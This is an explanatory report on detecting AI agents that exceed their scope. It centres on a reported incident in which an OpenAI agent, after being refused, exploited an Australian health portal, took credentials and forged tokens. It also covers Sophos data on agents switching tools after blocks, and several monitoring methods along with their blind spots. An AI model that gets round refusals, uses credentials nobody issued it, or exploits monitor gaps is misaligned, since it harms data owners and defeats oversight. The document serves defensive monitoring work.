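In a well-documented example from June 2026, OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria, as News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between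 about four and five in the morning on 19 June, it moved on to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal with figures on Australia's public health insurance. There it discovered that the server would run commands submitted through the portal's public interface without a login.

IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement of 28 September that the model ran commands on the server, wrote files to it and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but did not access individual patient records. OpenAI's first email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had reported no evidence of access to credentials. OpenAI changed its account within three weeks, and the change matters for linking because a stolen credential can connect a session to later activity.

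Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that blocks were telling the agent "no" and that it found a way around them, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the failed attempts and the successful one hit different organisations, and only OpenAI had a trace that covered both. OpenAI's security team documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of old runs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

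Chetan Arora, who teaches software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, told The Indian Express that the system should have treated a denial followed by a different attempt as a red flag. That sequence was informative in this case, but flagging it every time would produce a great many alerts. *When AI agents look like attackers*, an analysis by the security company Sophos of seven days of data from Windows machines in June 2026, describes a session in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download a legitimate installer for the programming language Python from its official website. Sophos's software blocked the download because the agent used a built-in Windows tool that intruders also favour. The agent tried several variations and, about ten minutes later, switched to another such tool, which a different rule blocked. Sophos says that changing method after a block used to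 distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, but that harmless agents now do it routinely.

The reason a request failed helps a monitor tell a sensible workaround from a suspicious one. A timeout or a missing page means a method failed, and trying another is sensible. A "forbidden" response means the owner does not want this agent to have the data, so trying a second route to the same data is much more suspicious. It also matters whether the owner offers the new route. An agent that moves from a broken chart to the site's download button is using the site as intended, while one that sends instructions to the server through a reporting form is not. A monitor can only make these distinctions if the trace contains the error's text or code, and many tool logs record only that the call failed.

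### Access that spreads beyond the scope

The second thing to look for is growth in what a session can reach, which might appear in the trace as the first contact with a new system, a switch to an administrator's role, or a request for a list of users. A monitor can keep a running list of the systems, folders and permissions the session has used and compare each addition with the agent's scope.

An agent's spread to more systems is, by itself, weak evidence of malicious behaviour. In the earlier example of a failed sales report, the agent might legitimately go from the error log to the database, then to the program that schedules the report, and finally to another machine, because each discovery gives it a reason to look somewhere else. A user may also widen the task halfway through. The monitor should record that permission as a separate event, or it will compare the agent's later actions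 with an outdated scope.

Arora describes the dangerous version as a gradual change with no single dramatic moment. He also points out that a monitor is only as good as the boundary it checks against, and that many organisations never write one down. This objection applies to every method in this section. For example, if nobody has specified whether the agent may open the payroll folder, even a perfect record of it doing so is little help in deciding whether it misbehaved.

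Another of the Australian cases shows how easily a check can use the wrong boundary. Information Age's September report quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying that the agent's contacts with three other government sites appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. Four days later, OpenAI's statement gave more detail about one of them, the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research. A model had used the bureau's public crime map and received configuration data, operational jobs and logs. A check on the destination alone would have missed this because anybody may visit the map, but a check on the kind of data returned would have flagged it, since answering a question about crime figures does not require a server's job logs.

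### A credential that nobody issued to the agent

Credential misuse usually leaves one trace when the agent reads a file, a setting or a browser store that contains a key, and another when somebody later logs in with that key. In its analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion, the security software company Elastic recommends watching for both. Software on the machine can detect the read, and the audit logs of the cloud or cluster can show the login. Neither record is enough by itself, because many programs read files that contain keys, and a login with a valid key looks legitimate to the system that accepts it.

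Ordinary coding agents often set off rules against credential theft. When Sophos counted the machines on which its rules had blocked something started by an AI agent, credential access made up 56.2% of the total and the execution of suspicious code 28.8%. The most common credential rule protects the passwords and cookies stored by a browser. An add-on called GStack set it off by decrypting browser data so that Claude Code could operate a browser. Sophos considers this "almost certainly benign" but thinks blocking it was right, since a thief would do the same.

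The 56.2% is a share of blocked activity, not of all agent sessions, so it does not mean that most agents touch credentials. It is also not a false positive rate, because Sophos does not report how many agents ran without setting off any rule. Sophos calls its analysis a first pass, and some of its examples are less clearly harmless than the browser add-on. In one, Claude Code listed the credentials stored in Windows while running with its permission prompts switched off. Sophos says this alone would be enough to get one of its analysts on a call.

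It can even be unclear who has been given a credential. The New South Wales crime map sends credentials to each visitor's browser so the page can request data. In Victoria, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a health agency's reporting system. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the system's information the agency meant to make available. Checking keys against a list of those the operator gave the agent would flag both cases as foreign, even though the crime map's key came with the public page. A better rule checks whether a key is being used for its intended purpose. For example, it would allow the map's key only for the map's own requests.

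Decoy credentials, also called honeytokens or canary tokens, remove most of this uncertainty. A defender creates a key or password that looks real, places it where someone searching for credentials would find it, and sets an alarm for any attempt to log in with it. The decoy opens nothing of value, and no program or employee needs it.

Reading a decoy credential is weak evidence of misuse, because a backup program or an agent searching a folder for a keyword may open the file that contains it. Trying to log in with the credential has almost no innocent explanation. The main exception is a security scanner that tests whether leaked keys still work, and the defender can list such scanners in advance. An agent that tries every key it finds to repair a fault may have no malicious purpose, and its user may be innocent, but the alarm is still correct because the agent is exceeding its scope.

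Decoy keys can also link a login attempt on another system to the session it came from, even if that system's log contains no session number and shows an unfamiliar network address. This works if the defender places a different decoy in every agent's environment, so that each key identifies its source. However, an agent that finds a real key first may never touch the decoy, and a capable agent may recognise a decoy that looks too convenient, so an unused decoy is not evidence that a session is harmless.

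### The identifiers that join events

Two suspicious events become one incident when they share an identifier. Most links rely on the six identifiers in the table, each of which misses a particular kind of connection.

| Identifier | Events it can join | Where the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Everything the agent's software records during one run | Outside services seldom receive the session number |
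| Agent | Actions by the same installed agent | The agent may be running many sessions at once |
| Parent process | Programs the agent starts, and programs that those start | The agent asks another machine or service to do the work |
| Delegating user | Actions on behalf of the same person | The person's own work appears under the same name |
| Credential | Logins to different systems with the same key | Several sessions or people hold the key |
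| Target | Attempts on one system by different routes | Popular systems also receive unrelated requests |

The parent process is one of the more reliable identifiers because the operating system records it without the agent's help. The parent is the program that started another program, and these links connect the programs in a session into a family tree. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works when each session has its own container, an isolated environment for running software. They ran 30 sessions, three at a time, and marked each one's activity. None of the 8,240 recorded events appeared in the wrong session's log.

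That result depends on the container. King and colleagues exclude agents that run directly on a shared machine, started before the recording, or are built into code editors. The family tree also covers only one machine. In the Australian cases, OpenAI's agents reached the Institute of Health and Welfare partly through third-party browsing and download services, so for those requests the Institute's logs would probably have contained the service's address instead of OpenAI's.

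A shared credential breaks the link in a different way. Suppose 40 sessions use the same account for a file store, and the store's log shows only that this account copied a confidential file at 14:02. Any of the 40 sessions could have copied it. An investigator may be able to narrow the list by checking which sessions were connected to the store at that moment, but if the agents were busy, more than one may remain. OpenAI's agents shared a credential for Artifactory in much the same way.

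To restore the link, the operator gives every session its own identity and a token that expires after, say, 15 minutes. The system that issues the token records the session, the agent and the user who delegated the task. When the file store logs the token's number, an investigator can look up all three. If another session presents the same token, that alone may signal misuse, because the issuer's records show which session received it. A stolen token soon stops working, and a session that still needs access must request a new one, which creates another record.

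The scheme can't rely on an ordinary token to show who is presenting it, because the token works for anybody who holds it. The store also needs independent evidence, such as a network address or a second key that never leaves the session's machine. An agent that steals the issuer's signing key can make tokens with any details it chooses, as OpenAI's agents did with Artifactory. Separate identities reduce the damage from a theft only if their permissions are narrow. Forty separate administrator accounts make the culprit easier to find, but each session still has as much power as it would with a shared administrator account.

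### An invented session

The session below and its severity levels are invented. An agent has to add up a region's public spending on road repairs. Its scope covers the published tables on a government statistics portal, where it has a read-only account, and one working folder on its own machine. The monitor receives the agent's trace, the machine's process records and the portal's audit log.

| Time and event | What joins it to the incident | Severity of the incident |
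|---|---|---|
| 10:02 The portal refuses a request for an unpublished table | Nothing yet. The monitor stores the event under its session and target | None |
| 10:03 The agent requests the same table through an interface that the public pages do not offer | Session and target, both the same as at 10:02 | Low |
| 10:06 A search program opens a credentials file in another team's folder | Parent process, because the agent started the program | Medium |
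| 10:07 Somebody logs in to the portal as its finance administrator | Credential, because the token matches one in the file | High |
| 10:08 The administrator's account lists the portal's other accounts | Credential, from the login at 10:07 | High |
| 10:10 The same account starts to download the portal's database | Credential and target in the portal's log, and parent process on the machine receiving the data | Critical |

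The refusal at 10:02 is very weak evidence of malicious behaviour, because people and programs routinely request things they aren't allowed to access. It becomes relevant a minute later, when the agent tries to reach the same table through an interface that the portal doesn't advertise. Even then, the severity stays low, because the agent might have found that interface in an old manual.

The access to the credentials file at 10:06 could still be harmless, since a program that searches every folder for the word "roads" will open that file along with everything else. The severity rises to medium because the file is outside the agent's folder and the agent has already tried to get round a refusal in this session. Without that earlier warning, the same event might only warrant a note.

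The login at 10:07 is the most important event to connect to the agent, and the hardest. The portal's log contains a different account name and no session number, so the login looks like an administrator starting work. The monitor can make the connection if it computed a fingerprint of each token in the file at 10:06. A fingerprint is a short code derived from the token, which lets the monitor compare tokens without keeping a copy of the secret. The process records also show a program under the agent opening a connection to the portal at the time of the login. With neither the fingerprints nor the process records, the monitor would have two unrelated cases, one about an agent's probing and another about a finance administrator downloading a database.

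In this example, listing the other accounts confirms that the agent is exploring with its new access, but leaves the severity unchanged because the login already showed that the access was improper. The download raises the severity because data are now leaving the portal.

Linking these events may be useful only if the records arrive in time. If the portal sends its audit log every 15 minutes, the monitor receives the login record after the download has begun. To detect the login sooner, it would have to rely on the agent's own trace, where the login appears immediately as an outgoing request. Because audit records can arrive late, the monitor must also be able to add them to an existing incident and revise its severity. The next section covers how a detector should calculate severity levels.

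### Grouping by similarity and by prerequisites

Researchers developed ways of linking alerts long before AI agents, because network sensors produced far more alerts than anyone could read. Valdes and Skinner (2001), in *Probabilistic Alert Correlation*, compared alerts feature by feature. For two alerts X and Y, they gave each shared feature j a similarity sⱼ between 0 and 1 and a weight Eⱼ for how closely they would expect that feature to match. The overall similarity is the weighted average:

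S(X, Y) = Σ Eⱼ sⱼ(X, Y) / Σ Eⱼ

A new alert joins the most similar existing group if the similarity score passes a threshold. An analyst can also require a minimum match for particular features.

This example applies the method to the spending session, using invented values. The account and the target each have weight 1, and the event type and the time each have weight 0.5. The requests at 10:02 and 10:03 have the same account and target. With a similarity of 0.8 for type and 1 for time, they score (1 + 1 + 0.4 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.97. The login at 10:07 has the same target as the 10:03 request but a different account. With a similarity of 0.6 for type and 0.8 for time, that pair scores (0 + 1 + 0.3 + 0.4) / 3, or about 0.57, so a threshold of 0.6 keeps the login out of the group.

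Lowering the threshold to 0.55 would add it to the incident. But if a real finance administrator logged in at 10:07, that login would have exactly the same features and score, so it would be added too. Similarity works well for grouping repeated attempts, such as a run of refusals from one source, but less well when an attack moves from one stage to the next, because the account, target or type of action tends to change. Valdes and Skinner addressed this by letting the weights depend on the situation. Their method can link several stages, but somebody has to know which features should change.

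*Constructing Attack Scenarios through Correlation of Intrusion Alerts* (Ning, Cui and Reeves, 2002) links alerts when one attack step could have made another possible. It describes each type of alert by its prerequisites, the conditions an attack needs to succeed, and its consequences, the conditions that may hold if it does. An earlier alert prepares for a later one if its consequences satisfy at least one of the later alert's prerequisites.

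This works well for the second half of the spending session. Opening the file gives the agent the administrator's token, which the login requires. The login gives it administrator access to the portal, which it needs to list the accounts and download the database. The four events form a chain even though they have different types and involve two account names.

The prerequisite method leaves out the two requests at 10:02 and 10:03 because both failed and so gave the agent nothing that the later steps needed. Yet such refusals are among the best early evidence against a persistent agent. Linking events by similarity would catch them, so the two methods complement each other. The prerequisite method also needs somebody to write down the prerequisites and consequences of every event in advance. If an agent finds an unusual way to get a token, the chain will break unless a rule describes the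 result regardless of how it was achieved, such as "the agent now holds a token for this account".

### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph records causes directly. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and its edges are actions such as starting a program, reading a file or sending data. Samuel King and Peter Chen used this approach in BackTracker, described in *Backtracking Intrusions* (2003). Given a suspicious file or process, BackTracker works backwards through the operating system's log to find what could have influenced it. In the spending session, an investigator could start with the half-finished download and follow the edges back to the program that requested it, the credentials file that the program's family had read, and the agent.

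Working backwards suits an investigation after the event, but a monitor that has to keep up with a session needs the links ready when the next event arrives. *HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) is designed for this. It turns the audit logs of many machines into one graph and searches it for patterns from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, such as reading a sensitive file or sending data to an outside address. Most patterns have prerequisites. For example, HOLMES counts outgoing data as a leak only if the graph connects it to earlier reconnaissance and an earlier compromise. When a pattern matches, HOLMES attaches a pointer to every process and file that the event influences, so it doesn't have to search back through millions of records each time.

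The main difficulty is that almost everything on a computer influences almost everything else. Milajerdi and colleagues give the example of a compromised web server that writes to its error log. When an administrator later displays the log with another program, the graph connects that harmless program to the attack. HOLMES measures the strength of such a link by the smallest number of separate ancestor processes that an attacker would have to control. If the attacker's process started the second program, the number is 1 and the link is strong. The administrator's program shares no ancestor with the web server, so the number is 2 and HOLMES can discard the link.

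HOLMES also learns which patterns occur in normal operation and ignores them unless an unusual amount of data is involved. It then rates the most severe event in each of seven attack stages, with 2 for low, 6 for medium, 8 for high and 10 for critical. A stage with no event counts as 1. The score of an incident is the product

S₁^w₁ × S₂^w₂ × … × S₇^w₇

where the weights w let an organisation stress some stages more than others. Because the numbers multiply, an attack that runs through several stages scores far higher than one with many alerts in a single stage.

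Milajerdi and colleagues tested HOLMES with data from a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency. Professional testers attacked a network of Linux, FreeBSD and Windows machines while ordinary activity continued. The evaluation covered nine attack scenarios and a two-week live exercise. HOLMES reduced about 3 million events in five days of logs to 86 suspicious steps. In another case, it condensed 10 million records into a 16-node graph of the attack. They report high precision and recall and a clear gap between the scores of attacks and of harmless activity. They set the alarm threshold using recorded data they already had, so the live exercise is the more demanding test.

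HOLMES would need changes for AI agents. It assumes that an attack comes from outside, and most of its later patterns require an earlier compromise. It counts reading data from an untrusted network address as a mild sign of compromise. An agent that browses the web does this constantly, and an overreaching agent that stays inside the company's network may never do it. HOLMES's measure of link strength would also be much less useful within a session. All the programs an agent starts have the agent as a common ancestor, so nearly every link between them counts as strong.

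The graph also cannot show whether a document influenced what the agent did next. It can show that the agent read the document and then opened the credentials file, but the decision to open the file happens inside the model, and operating system records do not capture what it depended on. The agent's written reasoning and the document's text may help, but the graph contains neither.

### Tool logs compared with system-call logs

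Linking events into one incident also depends on which events the monitor receives. Most monitors for agents read application-level logs, which contain the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools, the tool calls and their results. A monitor can instead record system calls, which are the requests that a program must make to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or send data. A tool may report that it has formatted a document while its system calls show that it also read a password file.

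In September 2026, King and colleagues made the first comparison of the two sources on the same agent sessions. They recorded 4,047 sessions of Claude Haiku 4.5 running in Claude Code, each in a fresh container. An average session produced about 3,500 system-call events. Some attacks came from altered tools or from text planted in files and web pages, while others came from the user or from poisoned memory files. The harmless sessions also started programs, read files and, where the tools required it, contacted outside services.

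The team then tested ten detectors on the tool logs alone, the system calls alone and both together. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the average AUROC across the ten detectors for five of the twelve attack types.

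| Type of attack | Tool logs | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading credentials directly | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Stealing data quietly through a log file | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Tampering with audit logs | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Planting false references in retrieved text | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Steering the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

Detection from tool logs was little better than guessing when an altered tool read a credential and wrote it to a log file, because neither action appeared in the agent's transcript. System calls showed both actions. They missed more than the tool logs did when retrieved text contained false references, since that attack only changes what the agent reads and writes and leaves no distinctive activity in the operating system. Only the combination of the two sources did well on attacks that steered the agent's preferences.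 The figure for audit logs is less certain than the others because it rests on only 11 harmful sessions.

The team tested ten detectors on types of attack that were not in their training data. Seven did best with system calls and tool logs combined. XGBoost, a statistical detector, rose from 0.750 with system calls alone to 0.850 with both. Adding tool logs to system calls did not always help, but all ten detectors did better with both sources than with tool logs alone. The highest score, 0.922, came from a small language model that the team had trained only on system calls. Falco, a widely used set of security rules for servers, reached only 0.572, which is consistent with Sophos's finding that a lot of ordinary agent activity triggers rules written to detect human intruders.

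The team's labelling of sessions may somewhat favour system calls. A session counted as harmful only if the recorded evidence showed the attack taking effect, and for many attacks this evidence was a pattern of system calls. When the team broadened the definition to include sessions where the agent used the poisoned material without a confirmed effect, the scores changed by at most 0.045. When they also included sessions where the poisoned material was present but unused, scores fell by 0.081 to 0.179, which is less surprising because nothing harmful had happened in those added sessions.

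The study leaves two practical problems for linking events during a session. The detectors judged each session after it had ended, so the scores do not show how early they would have raised an alert. King and colleagues could assign every system call to the right session but did not try to match it to a particular tool call. In the spending example, their records would show that something in the session opened the credentials file at 10:06, but a monitor would still have to work out whether the agent had asked for it or the search tool had done it unasked.

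## How do rules and statistics decide that a session has become an attack?

A detector can use a rule or a score to decide that a session has become an attack. A rule specifies a forbidden sequence, such as sending data outside the company after reading a password. A score adds up weak evidence, and the detector flags the session when the total passes a limit. Rules work well for dangerous combinations that people can describe in advance. Scores are more useful in cases like the invented road-spending session, where a refusal, a second route and an opened credentials file each had a possible innocent explanation. Both methods depend on the links between events, because a login that the monitor hasn't connected to the session can't complete a sequence or raise a score.

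### Rules that remember earlier events

Some useful rules need to remember only one fact. Suppose an operator wants to stop agents from sending anything outside the company once they have read a secret, such as a password file. The monitor keeps the session in one of two states and looks up each new event in the row for the current state:

| Current state | Agent reads a secret | Agent sends data outside | Any other event |
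|---|---|---|---|
| No secret read (start) | Allow, and move to "secret read" | Allow | Allow |
| Secret read | Allow | Stop the session | Allow |

Such a device is called an automaton. Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), calls it a security automaton and uses almost the same example, a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program and consults it before each step. If the current state doesn't permit that step, the monitor ends the program. The monitor can therefore allow an upload but block an identical one after the agent has read a password.

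Operators can run several automata at once and require the session to satisfy all of them, so they can write many small rules instead of one large one. Adding a rule never lets through an action that an existing rule forbids, although it may block more harmless work.

The method works only if the monitor can stop the program, the program can't alter the monitor, and the monitor recognises every relevant event. With agents, the last condition is the hardest to meet. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and the definition of "send" has to cover them all. At OpenAI, agents reached the internet through a service meant for fetching software packages. An automaton that counted only direct web requests as sending would have stayed in its second row and allowed everything they did.

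### What a monitor that can only stop a session can enforce

Schneider also asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps taken so far and can respond only by halting the program. He proved that it can enforce nothing except safety properties. In this technical sense, a policy is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point, after which no later step can repair it. Let σ be a run of the program, σ[..i] its first i steps, and Γ the set of runs that the policy allows. Then Γ is a safety property if

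σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ.

The argument rests on what the monitor can observe. It sees only one run, so it must judge that run without comparing it with others. It can't see the future, so it must stop a run that currently violates the policy, even if the next step would have fixed the violation, because the program might end before taking that step. If it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps.

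"The agent must not log in with a credential that nobody issued to it" is a safety property, because once the agent has logged in this way, nothing it does later can undo the violation. "The agent must eventually delete the customer data it copied" is not a safety property, because the agent could always delete the data later. Halting the session would make things worse, because the agent could then no longer delete the data. Adding a limit on the number of steps turns this rule into a safety property. A monitor can enforce "no more than 100 further tool calls while holding the data" by stopping the agent after the hundredth call, although the data would still be there. It can't enforce a ten-minute limit this way, because time keeps passing after the agent stops. To ensure the data is deleted, operators need a monitor with more powers, such as the ability to delete the copy itself.

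The theorem also explains why the two-state rule produces false alarms. The operator wants to keep the secret from leaking. A message leaks a secret if it would have been different had the secret been different, so identifying a leak involves runs that never took place. No monitor of this type can enforce that policy exactly. It can only enforce a stricter one, such as sending nothing after the secret has been read. That rule also blocks an agent that reads the database password it needs for its task and later posts an unrelated question on a public forum. A looser rule that allowed the question would also allow some real leaks.

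### Matching ordered chains of actions

Most attacks have more than two steps. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) presents an open-source monitor that examines each tool call before it runs and returns a verdict of allow, warn, block or review. The monitor has 170 rules for single actions and seven patterns for chains of actions. The data theft pattern, for example, is reading a sensitive file, encoding it and sending it to an outside address. The data destruction pattern is listing what exists, disabling a safeguard and deleting in bulk. The other five cover credential harvesting, privilege escalation, persistence (arranging to keep access), attacks through software dependencies, and reverse shells, which give an outsider a command line on the machine.

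Each step in a pattern specifies a type of action and a text pattern the action must match. AgentTrust takes the steps in order and searches forward through the session's history for the earliest action that fits each one. Other actions may come in between, and no action can count as two steps. Once the number of matched steps reaches the pattern's minimum, AgentTrust raises an alert and gives the new action the risk level of the whole chain.

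This method resembles the automaton, with the number of matched steps as its state, but its alert has a weaker effect. In Yang's example, AgentTrust blocks an upload because of the two steps before it. In the published pseudocode, however, a chain alert raises only the risk level and doesn't change the verdict. Operators who want a matched chain to stop the session should therefore check that it does so in their deployment.

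AgentTrust gave the expected verdict on 95.0% of 300 test actions. It objected to 2.3% of the harmless actions and failed to block 5.4% of those it should have blocked. On a further 630 actions, the paper gives its accuracy as 96.7% in one place and 95.4% in another. Yang had added rules after seeing AgentTrust fail on some of those 630, so neither figure shows how it would handle new cases.

The seven patterns are a reasonable design, but there is no evidence yet that chain matching works. When Yang switched it off, accuracy and missed attacks stayed exactly the same on both sets of tests, and each check took roughly 1.6 milliseconds less. The tests present one action at a time and clear the history in between, so no chain could form. Yang acknowledges this and plans a test with multi-step attacks.

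Text patterns can miss a dangerous command when it is disguised. AgentTrust rewrites disguised commands into plain ones before matching them. When Yang removed this step in another experiment, the share of dangerous actions that AgentTrust failed to block in the larger set rose from 6.4% to 15.7%. The OpenAI scanner that missed a disguised token had the same weakness. This weakness does more damage when a rule looks for a chain of steps, because one unrecognised step can leave the whole pattern incomplete.

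Ordered matching can also connect unrelated steps. A coding agent may search a project, read a settings file and, an hour later, upload its finished work. These actions could match "search, read, transmit", even though the upload contains nothing from the settings file. HOLMES avoids some of these mistakes by requiring a causal path between the steps, while AgentTrust checks only their order and content. Accidental matches are more likely in long sessions, because more actions could match each step of the pattern.

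### Adding up weak evidence

A rule treats a refused request as either relevant or irrelevant, while a statistical detector can give it a small weight based on how much more often refusals occur in attacks than in harmless sessions. If a refusal occurs in 30% of attacks and 10% of harmless sessions at a comparable stage, its likelihood ratio is 3. An event that is equally common in both has a ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way. A ratio below 1 is evidence that the session is harmless.

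The statistician Abraham Wald worked out in the 1940s how to reach a decision from such evidence as it arrives. His sequential test multiplies the ratios, starting from 1. Let α be the acceptable chance of flagging a harmless session and β the acceptable chance of missing an attack. After every event, the detector compares the product Λ with two limits:

- If Λ ≥ (1 − β)/α, it raises an alarm.
- If Λ ≤ β/(1 − α), it clears the session.
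- If Λ lies between the limits, it waits for the next event.

The upper limit, A, also limits the rate of false alarms. An alarm is raised only when the product reaches A, so any series of events that ends in an alarm is at least A times as likely in an attack as in a harmless session. Summing over all such series shows that alarms are at least A times as likely in attacks as in harmless sessions. The chance of an alarm in an attack can't exceed 1, so the chance of a false alarm can't exceed 1/A. With α = 0.001 and β = 0.1, A is 900 and the false alarm rate is at most about 0.0011, slightly above the intended 0.001. The argument for the lower limit is similar.

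Neither limit depends on how the ratios are distributed, so a designer can set both before collecting any data. The ratios do determine how long the test takes. If attackers behave almost like ordinary users, every ratio is close to 1 and the detector may need hundreds of events to reach a decision. The guarantee also assumes that the ratios are correct, which is much harder to ensure.

### The threshold random walk

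*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) uses Wald's test to detect computers that probe a network for services to attack. Someone who knows a network usually connects to machines that exist, while a scanner guesses and often fails. The detector therefore checks only whether each connection attempt succeeded. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about similar probing on 27 June.

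Jung and colleagues assumed that 80% of a harmless computer's connection attempts succeed, compared with 20% of a scanner's. Each failure therefore multiplies the score by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each success divides it by 4. They set the detection rate at 99% and the false alarm rate at 1%, so the alarm is raised when the score reaches 0.99/0.01 = 99. Three failures in a row bring the score to 64, and a fourth brings it to 256. Because some of a scanner's attempts succeed, the predicted average is 5.4 attempts before an alarm. On a logarithmic scale, each attempt moves the score up or down by one equal step, which is why they call the method a threshold random walk.

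They tested it on a day of recorded traffic from each of two California research laboratories, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the smaller International Computer Science Institute. The table compares it with the intrusion detectors Bro and Snort on the Lawrence Berkeley traffic, excluding worms and other traffic that Bro handled separately.

| Detector | Basis for an alarm | Scanners and suspects flagged (of 813) | Harmless computers flagged (of 2,811) | Average addresses tried before the alarm |
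|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold random walk | Product of likelihood ratios | 780 | 30 | 4.1 |
| Bro | 20 different addresses | 121 | 0 | 21.4 |
| Snort | 5 different addresses within 60 seconds | 91 | 57 | 14.1 |

The method wrongly flagged about 1.1% of harmless computers, close to the chosen 1%. All but one of these 30 computers were web crawlers, which do scan the site, or proxies, which pass on traffic from many users. At the smaller institute, the method flagged none of the 96 harmless computers and nearly all of the scanners and suspects.

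The high recall should be treated with some caution because Bro had already identified only 121 of the 813 computers as scanners. Jung and colleagues classed the other 692 as suspects because at least 80% of the addresses they tried had failed, which is almost the same evidence their detector uses. They admit that this argument is nearly circular but point out that the suspects otherwise behaved like known attackers. The evaluation also left out computers that had tried fewer than four addresses, since the method can't classify them. The evidence for the reduction in delay is stronger, because the random walk flagged all 121 confirmed scanners after an average of 4.0 addresses.

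Agents also probe, and a detector could treat refusals like failed connections. But the 80% and 20% rates came from network traffic in the early 2000s, and an agent working on an unfamiliar system may fail often for ordinary reasons. A designer would have to measure both rates again, preferably separately for each kind of task.

### Scoring the road-spending session

The next table applies the test to the first four events of the road-spending session, using invented ratios. The alarm limit is 900, for α = 0.001 and β = 0.1.

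| Event | Likelihood ratio | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 The portal refuses a request for an unpublished table | 3 | 3 |
| 10:03 The agent tries the same table through an unadvertised interface | 4 | 12 |
| 10:06 A program under the agent opens another team's credentials file | 8 | 96 |
| 10:07 The session logs in with the finance administrator's token | 15 | 1,440 |

The alarm sounds at 10:07, three minutes before the agent starts to download the database. No single event has a ratio near 900. But if the login had a ratio of 9 instead of 15, the product would be 864 and the alarm would not have sounded yet. Few organisations have enough recorded attacks to tell a ratio of 9 from one of 15.

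A score of 1,440 multiplies the prior odds of an attack, so it isn't the probability of one. Those odds are usually very low, which matters a great deal when an operator decides what an alarm should trigger.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the events are independent within attacks and within harmless sessions, meaning that one event doesn't make the next more or less likely. The first two events here may well not be independent. Suppose an administrator changed a permission by mistake, so the portal refuses access to a table that the agent is supposed to use. The agent then tries another interface, as many harmless agents would. Both events have the same cause, so counting them separately exaggerates the evidence of an attack.

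The correct calculation uses the ratio of each event given the events before it. If the refusal and the second attempt together are only 4 times as common in attacks, the refusal contributes 3 and the second attempt contributes 4/3 instead of 4. The full product is then 4 × 8 × 15 = 480, which is too low to raise an alarm. Raising one would take another event with a ratio of at least 1.9, and the listing of the portal's accounts at 10:08 could be that event. The correction is right about the early events, but in this session it delays an alarm about an agent that really is exceeding its scope. An operator might therefore use the score for ambiguous events and add a fixed rule that raises an alarm whenever a session logs in with somebody else's credential.

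The simple product can go badly wrong when events repeat. If software automatically retries a refused request and the detector counts a factor of 3 each time, seven refusals multiply to 2,187, and a harmless fault sets off the alarm. Jung and colleagues avoid this by counting only the first attempt at each address. For agents, a detector could count one refusal per target and cause. It would then lose some of the evidence that persistence provides, so it should still give weight to a new method of reaching the refused data.

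Dependence between events can also hide an attack. Jung and colleagues note that if successes and failures alternate exactly, the score rises and falls forever without reaching a limit. In an agent's session, the amount of ordinary work is a larger problem. If each routine file read has a ratio of 0.95, a hundred of them cut a score of 1,440 to about 9. But reading a hundred project files doesn't make the agent's use of a stolen password any more innocent. It is safer to give routine events a ratio of 1, which leaves the score unchanged.

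### Hidden Markov models

Wald's test assumes that a session is either an attack or harmless from beginning to end. That assumption fits overreach poorly, because the agent may work properly for an hour and change course after a refusal. A hidden Markov model allows for such changes by treating the session as a sequence of stages, such as ordinary work or probing. The monitor can't observe the stage, hence "hidden", but it can observe tool calls, and the likelihood of each call depends on the stage. "Markov" means that the chance of moving to a given stage depends only on the current one.

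The model needs two sets of probabilities, one for moving between stages and one for seeing each type of event in each stage. After every event, the monitor updates its estimate of the current stage:

new estimate(s) ∝ P(event | s) × Σ old estimate(r) × P(move from r to s),

where the sum runs over all stages r, and the sign ∝ means that the monitor rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the model has three stages: ordinary work, probing and credential misuse. A session in ordinary work stays there with probability 0.95 and moves to probing with probability 0.05. A session in probing returns to ordinary work with probability 0.1, stays in probing with probability 0.7 and moves to credential misuse with probability 0.2. A session in credential misuse stays there with probability 0.9 and returns to probing with probability 0.1. The agent then opens a credentials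 file.

| Stage | Estimate before | After allowing for movement | Chance of this event in the stage | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 60% | 60.5% | 1% | 14% |
| Probing | 35% | 28% | 5% | 33% |
| Credential misuse | 5% | 11.5% | 20% | 53% |

The estimate for credential misuse rises from 5% to 53%, partly because the event is more common in that stage and partly because the session already looked like probing. If the monitor had started at 98% ordinary work and 2% probing, the estimate for ordinary work would still have been about 70% after the same event. An event's effect on the estimates therefore depends on what came before it. The model also gives investigators a likely stage, which is more informative than a single score.

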